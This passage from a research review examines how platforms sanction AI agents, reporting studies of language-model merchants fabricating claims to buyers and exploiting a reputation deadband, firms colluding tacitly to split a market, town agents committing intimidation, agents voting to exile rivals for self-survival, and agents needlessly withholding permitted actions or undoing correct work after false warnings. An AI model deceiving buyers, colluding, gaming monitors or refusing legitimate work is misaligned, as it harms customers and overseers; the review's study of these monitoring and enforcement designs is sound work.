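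The platform also has to estimate how often satisfied buyers complain. Yang and colleagues suggest using the complaint rates of the sellers with the fewest complaints, assuming most of them are nearly honest. If almost every seller fabricates, as many of the models did under pressure, the estimate will be too high and the platform will forgive real deception.

A careful cheat can also stay inside the deadband. Yang and colleagues calculate that a seller who planned perfectly could mislead about 2.3% of buyers without penalty. That rises to 8.8% if misled buyers complain only 30% of the time, and to 12.5% if mistaken complaints become four times as common. Language models told to exploit the deadband fabricated too much and lost their reputations, but still misled 24–35% of buyers.

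### The effect on dishonest listings

The penalty alone barely changed how much the merchants fabricated. It protected buyers mainly by reducing the sales of merchants with poor ratings. Merchants became more honest only when the researchers added a short note to the prompt after a fall in reputation. In the note, the researchers attributed the fall to the merchant's most recent change and told the merchant to reverse that change.

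Without a lasting reminder, merchants went back to fabricating once their reputation recovered. The reminder lowered the fabrication rate by 57 percentage points in Gemma-3-27B and 62 in Llama-3.3-70B, the two models that fabricated most, and by 17 points in GPT-4.1-mini and 34 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. A neutral note at the same moments had almost no effect. Fabrication was still about 50% when merchants were told in every round that false claims damage reputation.

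Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants were acting in their own interest, because those whose reputations never fell kept fabricating. However, the note also directly instructed merchants to reverse their last change, unlike the neutral note. No group received that instruction without a loss of reputation, so the results don't show whether the merchants were obeying it or were concerned about sales. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may connect a falling rating with their own false claims without help.

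The same note could harm an honest merchant. If a burst of mistaken complaints lowered the merchant's reputation just after it added a true and useful detail, it would receive a note with an instruction to remove that detail. The deadband makes this less likely, but the study did not test it.

### Direct losses and holding back

Both studies measured what honest agents lose when a platform makes a mistake. The loss is wrongful removal in Ye and Steinhardt's experiment and sales lost to mistaken complaints in the marketplace. Neither figure is evidence that honest agents did less for fear of a sanction.

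The designs gave agents little opportunity to hold back. Ye and Steinhardt required every advertiser to post and every chatbot to answer in each round, so an agent could hold back only by writing something blander, which they did not measure. Yang and colleagues defined the honest seller as one that is always truthful, and its losses came from lower demand. To detect chilling, a study would have to vary the risk of wrongful punishment and count how many useful, permitted actions honest agents still take.

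Hyland-Wood and colleagues came closest to testing for chilling, but only for one useful act, reporting a crime. Agents of the two honest organisations filed three complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although the researchers had expected them to report less once the cheating host had ignored their complaints. Crimes against the honest side rose much less, from 11 to 21. This is evidence against chilling in one model, Grok, over two days of game time. It is only weak evidence about whether agents would give up other work that might itself attract a sanction.

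Agents can also withhold legitimate actions when they face no sanction. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, found that false warnings led agents to do this, especially when their instructions stressed caution.

A false accusation can also lead an honest agent to change work that was already correct. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, had agents complete a task correctly, or take over correct work, and then blamed that work for a later failure. The agents could not check the accusation, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for more evidence. Among the 14 models tested, the worst performer damaged its correct work in 60% of runs. One agent recognised that removing a website's security certificate setting would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway and caused an outage.

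These accusations carried no penalty, but they led agents to undo good work. So even a mild first step, such as a warning, could do harm if an innocent agent receives it. A platform could reduce that risk by stating the evidence in the warning and telling the agent to change nothing until its operator has checked the claim.

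## Language-model experiments on penalty ladders and exclusion

Ye and Steinhardt removed every agent that their platform found guilty, so their experiments did not test milder penalties. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a complete penalty ladder, with ways back to good standing, on pairs of language models running competing firms. Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%, but it is much less clear how many innocent firms the ladder punished.

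### A ladder for two competing firms

In each round, two firms chose how much to make of two products, and the price of each product fell as its total output rose. Each firm could make one product more cheaply than its rival. The setting came from an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024). The models divided the market without exchanging messages or being told to collude, and each firm took over the product it made more cheaply.

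Lin and colleagues' figures show how much two firms can gain by dividing a market. The price of each product was 100 minus half its total output, and a unit cost a firm 40 or 50 to make, depending on the product. If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and earns about 1,444 per round. If they divide the market, each makes 60 units of its cheaper product only and earns 1,800. Collusion therefore earns each firm about 356 more per round and raises the price buyers pay from about 63 to 70.

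Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used a simple program as the monitor, not a language model. It looked for firms that changed their output in the same direction at once, kept their output very similar for several rounds, dominated a product or concentrated on one product. The penalties rose in steps:

1. The firm received a warning, which cost nothing.
2. It paid a fine of 35% of the round's profit, rising to 75% and then 100% if violations continued.
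3. It had to stop production for a fixed period, such as five rounds.

Warnings and suspensions expired. A fined firm could also earn a credit if the market recovered for two rounds in a row, and each credit it used lowered its fine by one level.

The next table applies the fines to Lin and colleagues' market. The third column assumes that the monitor never fines a competing firm.

| Fine | Cost to a colluding firm | Share of rounds in which the monitor must fine it to make collusion unprofitable | Cost to a competing firm fined by mistake |
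|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 630 | 56% | 506 |
| 75% | 1,350 | 26% | 1,083 |
| 100% | 1,800 | 20% | 1,444 |

If a monitor catches a third of collusive rounds, collusion would be profitable at the lowest fine but not at the next. Escalating fines can therefore make up for a weak monitor if the firm colludes long enough to reach the higher ones.

The experiment compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each: the penalty ladder, a ban on collusion written into the prompt, and no rules. The two firms in each run used either the same model or two different ones, chosen from GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

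| Condition | Runs with strong or severe collusion | Runs with severe collusion | Average total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 71.1% | 50.0% | 79,829 |
| Written ban only | 68.9% | 44.4% | 76,711 |
| Penalty ladder | 24.4% | 5.6% | 66,815 |

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues judged severity by comparing each market with what honest competition would produce. In Lin and colleagues' market, a competing firm would put 64% of its output into its cheaper product, and a share above 84% would count as severe collusion. The ladder reduced collusion in all six pairings of models. The written ban made little difference on average, and two GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more under the ban than without any rules.

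These results are good evidence that enforcement works where a bare prohibition does not. None of the three conditions used a fixed penalty, so the experiment could not test whether rising penalties work better than fixed ones. Firms under the ladder, unlike those under the written ban, also received a notice every round with their current status and advice on how to recover. Some of the improvement may have come from that information rather than the fines.

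### How the ladder handled suspension

Over the 90 runs, the system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and only 12 suspensions. It refused another 244 requests for suspension because the signs of coordination had not lasted long enough. Suspension, the heaviest penalty, therefore also required stronger evidence, which is sensible when a single flag is weak evidence.

Refusing most suspensions probably also protected buyers, because suspending one firm in a two-firm market gives the other a monopoly. In Lin and colleagues' market, the remaining firm would charge at least 70 for the product it makes cheaply and at least 75 for the other, compared with 63 for both under competition. Buyers would be worse off than if the two firms had colluded. A platform with few suppliers of a service faces the same problem, since expelling one also harms customers.

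### Did the monitor punish innocent firms?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set their monitor to raise few false alarms so that it would not discourage competition, accepting that it would miss some collusion early on. But their totals do not separate correct sanctions from wrongful ones. The experiment also had no firms designed to be honest, so there was no known innocent group in which to count wrongful sanctions.

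At least one firm received a sanction in 81 of the 90 runs, and 43 runs ended with only mild signs of collusion, so at least 34 of those 43 runs included a sanction. Either the penalties persuaded colluding firms to compete, or the monitor penalised firms that were already competing. The large fall in collusion makes the first explanation likely for many of these runs, but it does not rule out the second for the rest.

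Innocent firms could have triggered some of the signals. Two firms that see the same fall in price may both cut production, and a firm has a legitimate reason to concentrate on whatever it makes most cheaply.

A fixed limit could also keep an innocent firm from recovering. The ladder gave no relief while market concentration, measured as the sum of the squared market shares, was above 0.65. Honest competition in Lin and colleagues' market produces a concentration of 0.54, so an innocent firm could earn credits. If the higher production cost were 59 instead of 50, honest competition would produce 0.66, and an innocent firm could never qualify. A platform that requires proof of recovery should therefore compare an agent's behavior with what honest agents would do in the same position, rather than use a fixed limit.

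One result weakly suggests that the ladder did not make firms too cautious. A firm that feared a fine for specialising might waste its cost advantage by spreading its output more evenly than honest competition requires. No run under the ladder ended with both specialisation and concentration at or below the competitive level. However, the score used the more specialised of the two firms, so it could have missed an overcautious firm if its rival specialised more.

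### An offender that kept offending

In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town, penalties appeared to deter most agents but not the worst offender. The next table gives totals over five runs of an early study, in which agents had to report crimes at a police station.

| Enforcement | Crimes by the main offender | Crimes by the other nine agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 152 | 39 |
| Penalties, with proof from witnesses | 249 | 18 |
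| Penalties, with proof from signed records | 251 | 9 |
| Software blocks the crime in advance | 0 | 0 |

The other nine agents committed fewer crimes under both kinds of penalty, even though only 28 reports led to a sanction. Few of them could have learned from being punished, so the description of the penalties in their prompts probably mattered more. This fits the results of Okamoto and colleagues, whose purchasing assistants changed their behaviour after reading about a fine. But the number of crimes varied widely between runs of the town, so chance could account for part of the difference.

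Punishment had little visible effect on the agents who received it. In a later study, where agents could report from anywhere, the punished agent committed another crime after 49 of the 57 sanctions. Seven of the other eight sanctions came in the last two hours of a run, when there was little time left to offend again.

Intimidation also brought a net gain even when proof was certain, because agents reported so few crimes. A conviction would have had to take away about 240 points instead of 210 to remove that gain. A ladder that raised the penalty by a fifth after the first conviction would have exceeded that level, but no condition included rising penalties.

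Blocking crimes in advance worked in every run and needed no verdict of guilt, but a blocked agent can look for another way to do harm. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues allowed a limited number of crimes, agents in one run used up their allowance of intimidation and moved on to punching. The researchers did not measure what honest agents lose when a platform blocks actions this way.

Experiments with language models give mixed results on penalties. In *Law in Silico* (Wang and colleagues, 2025), models making single decisions committed fewer crimes when they expected harsher punishment. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models often avoided joining a group that could punish its members, and contributed little, while some models without extended reasoning joined and cooperated. In a simulated market by Ng and Shen (2026), a mediator that guaranteed both sides of a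 trade did better than costly sanctions, and better than a court that checked complaints against a public ledger. A platform therefore cannot assume that a penalty that deters one model will deter another.

### Innocent agents under a dishonest judge

In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' final study, the cheating host imposed 55 sanctions on innocent agents over five runs. The two honest organisations had six agents between them, so each agent received an average of nearly two wrongful sanctions per run, and a run covered two days of game time. Each sanction was as large as the penalty for a real intimidation. It also reduced the agent's influence, which affected its pay. No innocent agent received a sanction when the host was honest.

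Victims kept reporting crimes after the host had ignored their complaints, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The reporting rate rose in all three runs that had crimes against honest agents on both days. The other two runs could not be compared this way, and under their rules the researchers counted them against the prediction. The researchers also predicted that victims would try to strike back, but the honest organisations' agents made only five blocked attempts to harm the host's agents when the host cheated, and six when it was honest. Nobody proposed removing any of the host's agents, although the rules allowed it.

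The agents may have kept filing complaints because they did not understand what was happening. Every agent's prompt stated that a reported crime would be proven from the record, which was false when the host cheated. An agent that trusted its prompt more than its experience would keep filing. On a real platform, such agents would keep using an appeals process that never worked, so a steady flow of appeals would not show that the process was fair.

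The researchers recorded how many work shifts agents completed and how often they voted, but the published results do not compare innocent agents' work before and after a false conviction, so they do not show whether wrongful punishment discourages useful work. Somebody could make that comparison from the public run logs. It would have to account for the loss of influence, which lowered an agent's pay and could have reduced its work even if the agent did not fear another sanction.

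### Exile by vote

A platform could let its members vote on exclusion instead of leaving it to a monitor or a host. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested this with groups of five language-model agents that shared a fishery for up to 12 rounds. An agent starved if it could not get seven fish per round from its catch and savings. The agents wrote laws as short computer programs, saw a preview of each law's effects, and voted. A law that passed took effect automatically and ran again in every later round.

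The agents proposed many exile laws and rejected nearly all of them. The table covers 2,171 proposals from the main experiment.

| Type of law | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| Limits on catches | 35.4% |
| Help for agents in need | 23.4% |
| Exile, with nobody removed in the preview | 7.1% |
| Exile, with the victim named in the preview | 1.6% |

These exiles were meant to leave enough fish for the other agents, not to punish, and the agents facing removal had usually done nothing wrong. The low approval rate is therefore encouraging for innocent agents, but it does not show whether voters would be as reluctant to expel an agent that had broken a rule.

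Voters were much more willing to approve an exile law when the removal lay in the future. Rehm took one exile law from the game, edited it to take effect either immediately or later, and had eight models vote on it. Only 8.3% of votes were in favour when the preview named an agent that would be removed at once, compared with 54.7% when the removal would happen only in a later crisis and the preview named nobody. Most voters understood the deferred law, since about two-thirds of those who saw its summary mentioned the removal in their reasons. Showing voters the full program code lowered approval of both versions but left a large gap between them.

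A follow-up suggests that timing affected votes more than naming the agent did. An immediate removal won 15.0% of votes when the preview described it only as affecting "1 agent" and 9.3% when it included a name. A deferred removal won 55.0%. Naming an agent mainly affected that agent's own vote. Adding the voter's own name to a deferred removal lowered approval by 38.6 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for another agent's name.

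General rules that members adopt before knowing whom they will affect can be fairer than votes on individuals. In the fishery, however, such a law could later remove an agent without another vote, so nobody checked whether it applied correctly in that case. One law that passed was also described as a fair lottery, but its code chose which agents to keep by how long they had been active. A platform that lets agents adopt expulsion rules should test them on example cases before the vote and review each expulsion when it happens.

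### Would a rule of due process help?

Rehm also tested how instructions changed votes on a fixed law that removed one named agent. One version of the prompt stated that removal was allowed only after a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning, and that the group could reverse it if the agent later complied. With this prompt, votes to remove another agent fell from 50.0% to 22.5%, and votes to accept one's own removal fell from 15.0% to 5.0%. A statement that the removed agent would not survive lowered votes to remove another agent only to 39.6%.

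The proposed removal met none of the conditions for due process, so every vote in favour broke the rule the voter had just read. More than a fifth of voters approved it, which is a high error rate. A platform should use software to check for evidence and a prior warning before allowing a vote, instead of relying on voters to enforce those conditions.

If four agents and the accused vote independently at these rates, and removal takes three votes, the rule cuts the chance of removal from 37% to 5%. But copies of one model may not vote independently. In the standard version of the test, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gave the same answer all five times they received a given ballot. If four identical voters always agree, the chance of removal is 22.5% even with the rule, and a majority vote protects the accused no better than a single judge.

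Extended reasoning seemed to increase the due-process rule's effect on models' approval of the law. In the most severe shortage, among the seven models that support extended reasoning, it raised approval of the unmodified law from 49% to 76%. When the prompt included the due-process rule, approval fell from 43% to 26%, although this fall varied so much between models that it could be due to chance. The difference between the two effects is more certain than the fall itself.

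Votes also depended on the voters' interests. When the prompt told agents to put their own survival first, votes to remove somebody else rose to 62.9%, and only 0.8% accepted their own removal. A vote among competitors could therefore become a way to eliminate rivals, much like the false reports in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations. In the same fishery, demand for exclusion fell when the group had another way to handle the shortage. An initial reserve of 100 fish reduced proposals to exile a named agent during the severe shortage from 118 to 15, because agents tried to share the reserve instead.

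None of the market, town or fishery experiments let a sanctioned agent appeal. Rehm mentions earlier work by Potter and colleagues in which models demanded an appeal before another model's shutdown, which suggests that models can recognise the need for one. That work does not show whether appeals would return innocent agents to work or how many guilty agents would win their appeals. None of the three experiments directly measured how much permitted work honest agents give up for fear of a mistaken sanction.

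### Repairing an agent instead of removing it

Some honest agents become harmful because someone has compromised them or because they have picked up false information from others. Removing such an agent stops the harm but also loses its useful work, so several recent defences try to repair it instead.

*INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attackers from the agents they mislead. It replaces a suspected attacker with a copy of a trusted agent, but only edits the messages of an agent it classifies as misled. *DART* (Kumal, Liu and Xu, 2026) gives agents with poor records fewer tasks and isolates those whose behaviour remains abnormal. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2026) describes a method that removes harmful images from an agent's memory and lets the agent continue.

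| Defence | Main result | What an honest agent loses after a misdiagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Share of agents giving wrong or harmful output fell from 18–68% to 2–23%, using GPT-4o-mini in five tests | Its role, memory and tools, or parts of its messages |
| Kumal and colleagues | The system contained 99.3% of malicious output | Some or all of its work |
| Ma and colleagues | Highest share of agents ever compromised fell from over 95% to below 5.47% | Recent or individual images in its memory |

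These results cover harmful output and compromised agents, but not how often each system replaced, isolated or edited an honest agent by mistake. In Ma and colleagues' test, repaired agents retrieved images and held conversations about as varied as those in an uncompromised system, which is indirect evidence that the repairs preserved most harmless content. Kumal and colleagues' system completed 99.8% of its tasks after isolating malicious agents, so enough capable agents must have remained, but some of the isolated ones could still have been honest.

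Zhou and colleagues found that removing attackers is not enough, because agents the attackers have already misled keep spreading the false information. Taking out the repair and replacement step hurt their system's performance more than taking out any other part. They also tested two versions of an earlier defence, AgentXposed, one that expels suspects and one that guides them back to correct behaviour. With GPT-4o-mini, an average of 40.2% of agents gave wrong or harmful output after expulsion and 40.0% after guidance, compared with 44.8% with no defence. Since neither version helped much, the comparison is a weak test of which response is better.

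How a system identifies suspects also affects who is harmed by its mistakes. Zhou and colleagues treat an agent's contact with a suspect as evidence against it, which makes sense when false information passes from one agent to its neighbours. But an honest agent can then come under suspicion because of its contacts. An agent that reviews other agents' work would be especially vulnerable, since its job requires dealing with bad agents.

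Kumal and colleagues' abnormality score has a similar flaw. It rises when an agent finishes late, fails a task or receives a task that doesn't match its skills. The system assigns the tasks, so a poor assignment can raise an honest agent's score.

Their milder step, giving fewer tasks to agents with a poor reputation, also restricts harmful agents very little. The chance of receiving a task is proportional to e^Φ, where

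Φ = λ₁*M* + λ₂*ρM* − λ₃*L*.

*M* is how well the agent's skills match the task, *ρ* is its reputation and *L* is its workload. All three lie between 0 and 1, and the three weights λ add up to 1. If two agents have the same skills and workload, their Φ can differ by at most 1, so an agent with the worst possible reputation is at least 1/e, or about 37%, as likely to receive a task as one with a perfect reputation. This limits the harm to an honest agent with an undeserved bad record, but it also means the system has to rely on isolation to stop a malicious one.

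Ma and colleagues' method is more precise. Each agent simulates future conversations while playing several characters. If its answers and the images it retrieves are both unusually repetitive, the system treats the agent as compromised. The system restores the agent's earlier memory if the problem is recent, but if it is older, the system repeatedly halves the set of stored images and tests them until it finds the harmful ones. Requiring both signs should reduce false alarms, but an honest agent with a narrow speciality might still look compromised because it naturally repeats itself.

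The running example gives a rough estimate of what repair could save. Suppose that all 20 harmful agents are honest agents with a fault, and that the platform attempts a repair after every flag. Each attempt permanently fixes a faulty agent with probability 0.80. A faulty agent then commits an average of 1 / (0.60 × 0.80) ≈ 2.1 harmful acts, compared with 1.7 under immediate expulsion. This adds about eight harmful acts in total, but the platform keeps all 623 honest agents that it would have expelled over 50 rounds, or about 75 for each additional harmful act. It also makes about 980 unnecessary repairs, roughly one per honest agent. If each repair stops an agent for one round, honest agents lose 490 units of work.

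Repair requires access to an agent's memory and messages, which a platform usually lacks when the agent belongs to somebody else. The platform can then only quarantine a suspected agent and ask the operator to fix it. This should work when the operator is also a victim of the fault, but it will not work when the operator wants the agent to cause harm. The platform still needs fines or exclusion for those operators, because losing one round of work to repair, worth 0.5 units, would deter only harmful acts that gain less than 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.3 units.
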